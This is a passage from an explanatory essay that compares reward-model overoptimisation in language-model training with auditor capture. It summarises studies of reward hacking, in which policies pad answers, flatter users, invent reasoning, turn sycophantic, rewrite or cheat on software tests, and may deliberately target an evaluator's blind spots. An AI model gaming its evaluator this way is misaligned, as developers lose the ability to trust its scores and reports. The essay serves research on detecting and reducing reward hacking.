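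Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without a theory that implied them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Since independent normal errors would have kept quality rising, the researchers attributed most of the fall to outputs unlike the proxies' training data.

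Later measurements of reward models build on this work, but its policies and reward models date from the GPT-3 generation, and it uses another model's score as the measure of true quality. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture and may have shared some mistakes. If so, the curves understate how far the proxies' scores would have drifted from human judgement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs. These methods have no separate reward model, so a developer who uses them can run into the same problem and have no evaluator to replace.

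### Reward hacking in 2026

Researchers now often discuss evaluator overfitting as part of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the proxy gap, the difference between an output's true value and the reward it receives, to compression. Human aims have many dimensions and a reward has one, so very different outputs can receive the same score. If a valid proof and a fabricated argument score equally well, training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

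The survey sorts the results by what the policy exploits:

- surface features, such as length and agreement with the user;
- shortcuts in reasoning, such as an invented argument for a correct answer;
- weaknesses of the particular judge, such as formatting that wins its approval;
- the surroundings of the evaluation, such as a software test that the policy can rewrite.

Padding, flattery, invented reasoning and formatting aimed at a judge's weaknesses are all evaluator overfitting if the evaluator stays fixed. Rewriting a test is different because it changes the evaluator. Wang and colleagues also list co-adaptation, in which the policy and evaluator change in response to each other, as a cause of reward hacking. Co-adaptation may make reward hacking worse, but it isn't required, since policies can learn to exploit frozen evaluators too.

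The survey overstates its case in calling the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee". It describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues as showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the same analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The example with normal errors alone shows that an imperfect evaluator doesn't always produce a fall.

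In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when training continues against a fixed evaluator. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Another language model, the verifier, took the place of a reward model fitted to comparisons. It checked each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that question. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier credited.

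Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which is cheap but not very accurate, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their judgements were never used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

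| Verifier | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini was the same model with the same instructions throughout these runs, so it did not become a worse judge. Part of the rise may have come from real improvements running out first, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved to the end.

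The verifier made much the same kinds of mistake throughout training. This is what we would expect if training kept producing more outputs that fell into the same gaps in the verifier. The researchers classified 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of them the verifier had accepted part of what a criterion required, in 35% it had treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it had accepted something related but not specific enough. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that two different evaluators can have much the same gaps.

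The rubrics were incomplete, so greater accuracy did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, three judge models using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

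Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel may share some of the verifiers' mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers to questions outside the training set. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to roughly 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If Claude were merely stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would not have fallen while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

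Yang and colleagues then left a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. With this change, the science score fell by 16 points instead of about 22. This suggests that a fixed target contributes to the problem, though most of the fall remained. The study is not fully independent confirmation of Mahmoud and colleagues' results, because both teams include researchers at Scale AI and drew on the same collection of rubrics.

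### What a frozen reward model lacks

A reward model with fixed parameters stores nothing about the policy it scores. A developer could delete it halfway through training and reload the original file, and every later score would be the same. By contrast, if we could erase an auditor's eight years of acquaintance with a finance director, we would remove the source of the familiarity threat.

A reward model has no stake in the result. It earns no fee from the policy and has no earlier decision to defend. Unlike the officials in Abbink's bribery game, it has no expectations about future dealings that rotation could change.

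An auditor can discover a misstatement and keep quiet, but a reward model only produces a score and has no knowledge to withhold. Its internal calculations may contain information about a flaw that the score doesn't reflect, but this limitation is fixed, however familiar the policy becomes.

The closest thing to a history here is in the policy, whose parameters carry the effects of earlier scores. Best-of-n selection can overfit a reward model without even that, because earlier choices don't affect later ones. The time a reward model has been in use is therefore a poor guide to when it will become unreliable. It could score outputs for ten years without any overfitting if nobody used the scores to select or train anything. Using it to pick the best of 60,000 answers could overfit it in an afternoon.

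### Whether exploiting an evaluator takes intent

Researchers often write that a policy "exploits" or "hacks" its reward model, but the policy doesn't need to know about a weakness or intend to use it, as a dishonest client would. In the example with 16 answers, sorting the scores was enough to find the evaluator's errors. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring answers regardless of why they score well. If padded answers score better, they become more common, even if the policy contains no representation of the reward model.

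Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, yet training still overfitted the proxies. They also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overfit the proxy more. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result provides no evidence that overfitting depended on how capable the policy was.

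Researchers can also create the weakness themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test system that plants known biases in a verifier to study how they set off reward hacking. The policy had no part in creating those biases.

More capable models may exploit an evaluator deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe policies that model their evaluator and aim at its blind spots. Intent could help a policy find the evaluator's errors sooner, and it would give developers a serious reason to distrust that policy. But the overfitting would still not be capture so long as the evaluator stayed fixed. Similarly, a client who deliberately hides a false entry where an auditor never looks has not captured the auditor.

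### How this differs from ordinary overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training data too closely and does worse on new examples of the same task. This can happen to a reward model that memorises the raters' comparisons, and developers can detect it by testing the model on comparisons they held back. A reward model that passes this test may still have many errors that the policy can exploit, because the held-back comparisons usually resemble the training data and the trained policy's outputs may not.

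Evaluator overfitting can also happen without the policy overfitting its own training data. Lambert explains that ordinary overfitting shows up as a gap between training and held-out data on the same measure, whereas in over-optimisation the measure itself diverges from the goal. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the policy kept rising on questions outside the training set. The policy had learned how to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini, and this carried over to new questions. Training on more questions of the same kind would not necessarily have helped.

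The two problems are still related. Gao and colleagues describe ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a limited sample stands in for performance on everything else. One problem can also worsen the other, since a reward model that has memorised chance patterns in its training comparisons has more errors for the policy to exploit.

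## How to tell capture from overfitting

In both capture and overfitting, an evaluator increasingly approves work that it should have marked down. To tell them apart, we can have the evaluator rescore old work. If it gives higher scores than before, the evaluator has changed, which suggests capture. If the scores are the same, the cause must be in the newer work, which suggests overfitting.

### Splitting the growth in overrating

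Let B(E,P) be the average amount by which evaluator E's scores for a sample of outputs P exceed those of trusted judges. If E scores three outputs 7, 8 and 6, and trusted judges score them 6, 8 and 4, E has overrated them by 1, 0 and 2, so B is 1.

Write E0 for the evaluator at the start and E1 for the same evaluator now, and P0 and P1 for the early and the recent work. The growth in overrating splits into two parts:

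B(E1,P1) − B(E0,P0) = [B(E1,P0) − B(E0,P0)] + [B(E1,P1) − B(E1,P0)]

The first bracket is the evaluator term, which measures how the evaluator's treatment of old work has changed. The second is the work term, which measures how much more the present evaluator overrates new work than old. The equation always holds because the two B(E1,P0) terms cancel.

Here are two invented cases in which overrating starts at 0.2 and ends at 1.0:

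| | B(E0,P0) | B(E1,P0) | B(E1,P1) | Evaluator term | Work term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor who has grown lenient | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reward model after long training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Measuring only the start and the end would show the same growth of 0.8 in both cases. But in the first case, a successor who judged as the auditor originally did would undo most of the damage. In the second, a successor that scored by the same rule would overrate the new work by 1.0 from its first day.

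A frozen reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so the evaluator term is zero for each output as well as on average. A developer can therefore check that the model is frozen by storing a few hundred outputs and scoring them again later. If the scores differ by more than rounding, someone has changed the model, its instructions or the software around it.

A raw reward score can't be compared with a person's rating, but a developer can put both on one scale by comparing every output with a fixed reference answer. If the reward scores imply that people would prefer an output to the reference 90% of the time, but people prefer it 60% of the time, the reward model has overrated it by 30 percentage points.

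A small term may be due to chance. Suppose the amount of overrating varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 1, and each sample has 100 outputs. Each average then has a standard error of 0.1, and the work term, which is the difference between two averages, has a standard error of about 0.14. Noise could easily explain the auditor's work term of 0.1, but not the reward model's 0.8.

### A similar split for prediction models

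Statisticians have a closely related problem when a prediction model does badly in a new place. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but for only 61% in Maryland.

Maryland may have more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict. It may have kinds of people who were rare in the West Virginia data. Or people with the same demographics may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Cai and colleagues estimate how much each of these differences contributes, because they call for different remedies. If Maryland only has more of the hard cases, giving more weight to some of the West Virginia data may be enough. If the link between demographics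 and employment differs, the developer may need new data from Maryland or new variables.

In that problem, the model stays fixed while the outcomes it predicts may change, whereas with evaluators we hold the trusted judgement fixed and ask whether the evaluator has changed. The cases also differ in what a researcher can observe. Cai and colleagues can compare the link between demographics and employment only for kinds of people found in both states, so they weight each kind x in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are its shares of the two populations. A kind that makes up 10% of both states gets a weight of 0.05, while a kind that makes up 20% of one state and 1% of the other gets less than 0.01.

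If the evaluator can score old work again, we don't need to find work of the same kind in both periods, because it can score an output even if no one still produces outputs like it. When we only have records in which each piece of work was judged once, as in most research on real audits, a researcher has to rely on whatever similar work exists in both periods, and there may not be much after a long relationship or a long training run.

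### Where the split can mislead

An evaluator term above zero is not proof of capture, because an evaluator can also change by learning. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the shipping business begins by marking down good accounts, so that B(E0,P0) is −0.7. Three years later she understands the business and B(E1,P0) is 0. Her evaluator term is 0.7, the same as the lenient auditor's, but she has become accurate. So we have to check both how far the evaluator moved and where it ended up.

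Boredom can also produce a positive evaluator term. A rater who reads carefully in the morning but skims in the afternoon will miss more errors in the same text later in the day, with no relationship or incentive involved.

The work term can also have an innocent explanation. If a company buys a foreign business that its auditor doesn't understand, she may overrate the new accounts even though nobody chose the purchase with her weaknesses in mind. In training, a developer can test for such an explanation by having the evaluator score outputs that changed for some other reason, such as those of a policy trained against a different evaluator. If the first evaluator overrates those less, its own scores probably drew the policy toward outputs it overrates.

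The size of each term can depend on which change we take first. Suppose an auditor would originally have overrated the old accounts by 0.2 and the new ones by 0.4, and today overrates them by 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

| Order | Evaluator term | Work term |
|---|---|---|
| Change the evaluator first, then the work | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Change the work first, then the evaluator | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

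This could happen if the auditor had become lenient mainly about estimates while the client moved more of its profit into estimates, so that each change made the other more harmful. Either order is valid, and researchers use both. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which analyses prediction models, changes the inputs first and then measures the altered relationship on the new inputs. Reporting the overlap separately is clearer. In this example, the change in the evaluator alone would have added 0.3, the change in the work alone would have added 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 arose because both happened.

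To find the overlap, we need the original evaluator's opinion of the new work. A developer can get this by reloading an old reward model, but nobody can recover the judgment an auditor had eight years ago. A colleague who has never met the client is a rough substitute. A frozen reward model avoids the problem because E0 and E1 are the same, so both orders give the same answer.

Trusted judgement may also be missing, but we can still calculate the evaluator term if we can get the old work scored again. Both of its parts subtract the same trusted scores for the same outputs, so those scores cancel, leaving the average rise in the evaluator's own scores on old work. Without trusted judgement, though, we can't tell whether the evaluator has become lenient or has stopped being too harsh.

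The work term has no such protection, because higher scores on new work may mean that the work has improved. A benchmark that shares the evaluator's mistakes will also make us underestimate the term. If the true work term is 0.8, but the benchmark overrates the new work by 0.3 more than the old, we will measure 0.5.

The split can also miss capture entirely, because it measures only growth in overrating. An auditor who goes easy on a client from the first day to keep the fee might overrate its accounts by 0.8 both at the start and ten years later, in which case both terms would be zero.

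### The name-swap test

We can detect an auditor who was lenient from the start by testing whether she scores the same work differently when someone else submits it. Suppose we take 40 disputed accounting entries, each with its supporting documents, and put the client's name on a random 20 and an unfamiliar company's name on the rest. If she rates the first group 7.4 on average and the second 6.6, the client's name raises her ratings by about 0.8 points, give or take sampling error. We can run this test without a trusted judgement or a record of how she used to judge.

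Some of that gap may be reasonable, since 15 years of honest books are evidence that a company deserves more trust than an unknown one. To account for this, we can give the same entries to auditors who have read about the client's record but have never dealt with the client. If the client's name adds 0.3 points to their scores, about 0.5 points of the first auditor's gap are left to be explained by the relationship and the fee.

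The name-swap test can miss capture that affects how an evaluator treats everyone. Suppose a client persuades its auditor that booking sales early is normal in its industry, and she starts to accept the practice from every company. Swapping names would not reveal the change, but having her score old work again would, because she would now pass entries she used to question. Each test can detect problems the other misses, but neither can show whether the client's argument was sound.

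If a reward model's only input is the prompt and the output, changing the name of the output's author anywhere else cannot change the score. If the name is in the text, the score may change, because raters may have preferred answers that included it. That would be a bias fixed in the reward model before the policy's training began.

With names swapped and old work judged again, the commonest cases look like this:

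| Case | Scores on old work | Overrating of new work compared with old | Effect of swapping names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor who grew lenient with one client | Rise | Little difference | Yes |
| Auditor who was lenient with one client from the start | No change | Little difference | Yes |
| Auditor who grew careless with everyone | Rise | Little difference | No |
| Evaluator that has been overfitted | No change | Greater | No |

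### A student who crams for a known examiner

Suppose a course has 20 topics, and the examiner has set questions on the same six for years. One student learns those six well enough to answer 90% of possible questions on them, but can answer only 20% on the other 14. He gets 90% in the exam, but would average 41% over the whole course. Another student, who can answer 55% of questions on every topic, would get 55% both in the exam and over the whole course, so the exam ranks the first student higher even though he knows less of the course.

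The first student's 90% is a case of overfitting. The examiner hasn't changed, and she would give last year's scripts the same marks again. She would also give his script 90% with any name on it. She may never have met him, and he has done nothing dishonest. Replacing her with a colleague who sets questions on the same six topics would make no difference, but she could solve much of the problem by drawing her questions from all 20 topics.

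Flattery is harder to classify, because it appeals to the examiner's vanity and so can look like capture. Suppose a student fills his essay with praise for her book. If she has always given extra marks for such praise, whoever wrote it, he has found an existing weakness in her marking, which is overfitting. It would be capture if he had won her over through weekly visits to her office and she then gave his essay a higher mark than she would have given the same essay from a stranger.

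### A company that hires its former auditor

A company can also learn its auditor's habits by hiring someone who worked on its audits. Suppose an audit partner leaves her firm to become finance director of a company she used to audit. She knows that the audit team examines every sales invoice above $50,000 and very few below that amount. If she enters a false sale of $180,000 as four invoices of $45,000, the team will probably miss it.

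The partner has overfitted to a team of human auditors, who would miss the same four invoices under any other finance director. She may also have captured them. If she trained half the team, they may accept an optimistic estimate from her that they would have challenged from a stranger.

US law restricts such moves. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent position worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the year before the new audit began. A company that hires one of its auditors as chief executive must therefore find another audit firm.

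The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* extended the ban to other positions that oversee financial reporting, including seats on the board. The ban applies to the lead and concurring partners and anyone else on the team who provided more than ten hours of service. The SEC counts the one-year wait in complete audit periods, so it can last much longer than 12 months. In one of the SEC's examples, the firm would lose its independence if a person who last worked on the audit in March 2003 took such a post before March 2005.

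The reasons Congress recorded are mostly about capture. According to *Senate Report 107-205*, witnesses wanted to protect the integrity of audits and close "the revolving door" between audit firms and their clients. A former head of the General Accounting Office and a former chief accountant of the SEC both asked for a two-year cooling-off period. The chief executive of Deloitte & Touche opposed any cooling-off period because of the cost. The committee considered one, two and three years and settled on one. In explaining its choice, it did not mention that a former auditor might use her knowledge of the audit plan.

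Before Congress acted, the Independence Standards Board was already concerned about a former auditor's "knowledge of and relationships with the audit firm", according to the SEC. Such relationships can lead to capture, and knowledge of the firm can lead to overfitting. The board let a firm keep the client without a waiting period if the firm took steps that effectively removed the risk.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, has separate remedies for the two problems. The version of its *ET Section 101 Independence Integrity and Objectivity* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 covers cases where a firm's former professional takes a key position at a client. The audit team must consider changing its procedures in case the person's knowledge of the audit plan makes the audit less effective. The firm must also assess whether the team has the experience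 and stature to deal with a former colleague. If that person joined the client within a year of leaving the firm and works closely with the team, a suitable reviewer must check whether the team remained sceptical.

A year's wait may weaken a friendship, but the partner's knowledge remains useful if the team still ignores invoices below $50,000. Changing that threshold without telling her would immediately make her knowledge much less useful, but wouldn't affect the friendship. Similarly, a new lead partner who follows the old audit plan may defer less to the finance director and still miss the four invoices.

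An auditor may also favour a client because she hopes for a job there. If a member of the audit team is seeking or discussing a job with the client, or has an offer from it, the PCAOB requires her to report this promptly and leave the audit until the matter is settled. The firm then considers whether to have her work redone. These requirements guard against capture by an incentive, and they apply however long the auditor has known the client.

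Human auditors can therefore be subject to both capture and overfitting, sometimes because of the same person, so we can't conclude that an evaluator has been captured just because it is human.

### Inspectors who return to the same restaurants

These tests can be hard to apply to real records, such as those from restaurant inspections. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied what happens in Florida when the same inspector returns to a restaurant and when a new one takes over. After adjusting for differences in the inspectors' criteria, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on the second visit. This means the previous inspector left out 12–15% of the violations a new one would have reported.

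Allowing for inspectors' criteria matters because inspectors differ in strictness and in what they care about. Without this allowance, a strict inspector taking over from a lenient one would make rotation look more effective than it is. Jin and Lee conclude that the remaining gap is probably due to attention, since inspectors look harder on a first visit than on later ones.

If they are right, the inspector has changed, so this is not overfitting. But it isn't capture either, because her attention has slipped through repetition, not from any wish to help the owner. The name-swap test would not distinguish this from capture, because an inspector who is bored with a kitchen would look harder at it if she believed she had never been there, and so might one who is fond of its owner. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether she failed to see the violations or saw them and didn't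 write them down. A second inspector who went along and kept a separate record could help us find out.

Another Florida study makes the attention explanation more plausible. The state gave inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of about 1,000 violations they might check for. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* examined inspections from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the devices led to 11% more detected violations. Inspectors had evidently been missing violations that a reminder could help them find. This was an honest change in the evaluator, but it meant that a restaurant's record could get worse after the devices arrived even if its kitchen was as clean as before.

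Restaurants may have adapted as well. An owner who learns that the usual inspector always checks the refrigerators and never looks behind the ovens has a reason to clean the refrigerators first. A new inspector with different habits would then find more violations, even if the old one had been as careful as ever. Adjusting for each inspector's overall strictness or usual focus may not fully remove this effect, because the owner is responding to one inspector's habits.

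An experiment could separate capture from overfitting by sending in new inspectors who make only the old inspectors' usual checks. Suppose the old inspectors record 100 violations, and the new inspectors find 112 using the same checks and 116 when free to look anywhere. The old inspectors overlooked or let pass the 12 extra violations found with their own checks. The other four lie outside those checks. If those four appeared only after the owners learned the inspectors' habits, they are the result of overfitting.

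Rotating inspectors could reduce all of these problems at once, which helps diners but makes it hard to know why rotation worked. Lennox reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced partner rotation specifically to bring a "fresh perspective" to audits. The Senate committee hoped for eyes that were both "fresh and skeptical". A new inspector is likely to be more attentive because the place is unfamiliar, has no friendship with the owner, and probably has different habits. Only the different habits would help against a restaurant that had adapted to the old inspector's checks, and a new inspector using the same short checklist would not bring them.

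## What retraining or replacing a reward model achieves

When a policy has overfitted a reward model, the developer can retrain the reward model with newly judged outputs from the current policy. The developer can also replace it with a different reward model, which may have been trained on no new data, or bring back one from earlier in the project. Only retraining is sure to add information about the outputs that the current reward model overrates.

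### What new comparisons add

In the earlier case, a reward model learned to favour length from answers of 50 to 300 words. Suppose the policy now pads its answers to 600 words. The reward model scores a padded answer two points above a concise one, which implies people would prefer the padded answer 88% of the time. The developer shows raters 100 such pairs, and they choose the padded answer in only 30. To fit these choices, the reward model has to score the padded answer about 0.85 points, or ln(0.70/0.30), below the concise one.

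Training then favors the concise answer. If the two answers start equally likely and β is 1, a fully trained policy gives the padded answer 7.4 times as often as the concise one under the old scores, and less than half as often as the concise one under the new scores.

The original comparisons include no 600-word answers, so a different reward model trained on them could score padding lower only by chance. An earlier reward model is unlikely to do better, because the comparisons it was trained on may be even less like the policy's current answers.

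Developers can also get more out of the comparisons they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) refitted the reward model during training without new data, giving more weight to old comparisons of outputs that the current policy was likely to produce. The reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs, and training reached a higher final reward than with the standard method. But reweighting adds no new information. If one old comparison in 50 involves a very long answer, reweighting can make those comparisons count for more, but it can't help if no comparison involves one.

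### Four rounds of fresh judgements

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining in a simulation like the one Gao and colleagues used. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers fitted a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, to these choices and trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds, and tracked the gold score on 2,000 held-out instructions.

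In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. The researchers retrained the reward model and restarted the policy each round, and in the fourth round the gold scores stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

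Developers who retrain must decide what to do with comparisons from earlier rounds. Keeping all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, also prevented the collapse but gave lower gold scores. By the fourth round, keeping all comparisons gave the reward model 4,000 instead of 1,000, so much of the advantage may come from quantity. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that old comparisons helped mainly by making the dataset larger.

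The version that used only the newest comparisons is more informative about retraining itself, because its fourth reward model had no more data than its first. The fourth model's data came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model, and this was enough to keep the gold score positive, whereas it had collapsed in the first round.

Wolf and colleagues also combined earlier reward models with the newest one by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters, or taking the lowest score. If three models score an answer 9, 3 and 3, for example, the average is 5 and the lowest is 3, so taking the lowest ignores the one high score. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods did much better than using the newest model alone. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the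 result of pooling all the comparisons. Old reward models can therefore help when combined with a new one, though this doesn't show that bringing one back alone would help.

The simulation favours retraining in one respect, because the gold model that judged the new outputs also defined true quality, so every new label was correct by definition. Human raters disagree with one another, and some may like the padding too. If raters overrate the same outputs as the reward model, their comparisons will confirm its mistake.

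The rounds of retraining also may never settle. They have settled when training a policy against the reward model, then refitting the reward model to that policy's outputs, produces the same reward model again. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a point, but it applies only when small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, because a small β turns small differences in score into very large differences in how often the policy gives each answer.

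### Resetting the policy

A developer also has to choose where the policy starts in each round. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting it from its initial version, continuing from the end of the previous round, and starting from parameters partway between the previous round's start and end.

Restarting was the most robust choice. Policies that carried on also overfitted the second reward model and didn't recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted improved every round, even though the researchers chose the reward model's comparisons in the same way. Starting partway between the two gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overfitted most badly did not recover.

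The researchers attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy sometimes produces, so correcting the reward model has little effect if the policy hardly ever produces the outputs that should score well. If a policy now writes a concise answer once in 10,000 attempts, and each batch contains 256 answers, the corrected reward model will score a concise answer about once every 39 batches.

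A developer who replaces a reward model can also reload the original policy, which removes everything the policy learned about the old reward model during training. An audit regulator can make a company change its auditor, but it can't make the managers forget what they learned about the old one. A finance director who knows that the audit team ignores invoices below $50,000 still knows it when a new partner arrives.

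The version of the experiment closest to auditor rotation is therefore the one that changed the reward model but kept the same policy, and that version did worst. The new reward models alone do not explain the better results.

Resetting the policy throws away real improvements along with the exploits, and the developer has to pay for the training again. It also does little without a better reward model, because a fresh policy trained the same way against the same reward model will probably find many of the same errors.

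### When retraining leaves the error in place

New comparisons can fail to correct an error even if the raters judge them perfectly. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports an experiment on a policy with an unwanted bias in its answers. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The researchers added the rankings to the old data, fitted a new reward model and used it to train a new policy, starting again from the initial one.

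The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed the growth only in the fifth, when answer quality also improved more slowly. The study attributes the delay to the new data, in which most comparisons were between two biased answers because nearly all of the previous policy's answers had the bias.

A little algebra shows why such comparisons don't help. Suppose the reward model adds b points to any answer with the bias, and write q for the rest of the score and f for a number that is 1 if the answer has the bias and 0 if it doesn't. The gap between answers A and B is then:

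r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B))

If both answers have the bias, f(A) − f(B) is zero and b drops out, so collecting more such comparisons does not reduce the uncertainty about b. A developer could avoid this by pairing the current policy's answers with answers from its initial version, which mostly lack the bias.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make a broader argument that retraining can reinforce the errors a policy exploits. They point out that the policy's outputs affect the next reward model, while standard training treats the present one as fixed. A policy trained with that effect in mind would maximise a different reward:

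r(y) + g · I(y)

Here I(y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if slightly more of output y were added to its next training set. The direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest is g. If raters dislike padded answers, adding more of them to the training set lowers the scores of a policy that pads. The second term is then negative, and training discourages padding before the reward model has learned to give it lower scores. Standard training omits this term. Gauthier and colleagues added an approximation of it as a penalty and report that this prevented the collapse in small simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

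Their small experiments suggest that collapse is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Suppose people like 300-word answers best, but the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by one number. When the model is fitted to short answers, it learns a positive number, so the policy writes longer and longer answers. When it is refitted to those long answers, it learns a negative number, and the policy writes shorter and shorter ones. Neither number gives 300-word answers the highest score, however good the raters are.

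The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The proofs assume that the reward model always has a single best fit, but large neural networks generally don't have one. The theory also assumes that the reward model learns only from the current policy's outputs, while the best method in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues kept the old comparisons and restarted the policy.

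### Retraining on a list of known exploits

A developer who knows exactly how a policy exploits a reward model can try to teach the reward model to stop rewarding that behaviour. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model from the Qwen3.5 family to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

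Training against the reward model alone produced obvious habits. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a separate run, a language model examined the policy's replies and found 20 faults that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once and lecturing patients about why a technique works.

The researchers then made about 15,000 new pairs, each containing a reply with at least one of these faults and a preferred reply with none. They added the pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the policy's MindEval scores rose and then fell, while its scores from the reward model kept rising.

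The language model found 15 faults this time, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set. One was ending a conversation with a curt reply such as "Night.", almost the opposite of the padding the first reward model encouraged. But asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words at length appear on both lists, so the new pairs did not fully remove even the known faults.

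The new reward model was not fully independent of the old one. To count as preferred, a reply had to avoid the listed faults and score in the top quarter on the old reward model. If the old model overrated flattery and flattery was not yet on the list, flattering replies could enter the new data as preferred replies. The experiment is good evidence that fixing known faults is not enough, but it gives much less evidence about retraining with fresh judgements from psychologists.

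*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a similar repair. The researchers trained one policy to find a reward model's weaknesses, retrained the reward model on that policy's outputs, and then trained a new policy against the retrained reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, was 43.1% with the repair and 67.6% without it. The rate of cheating on programming tests was 32.3% with the repair and 56.9% without it.

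These figures count exploits the researchers chose in advance, whereas MindEval rates whole conversations. Retraining can make a known exploit less common while others spread, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### Correcting the score while training continues

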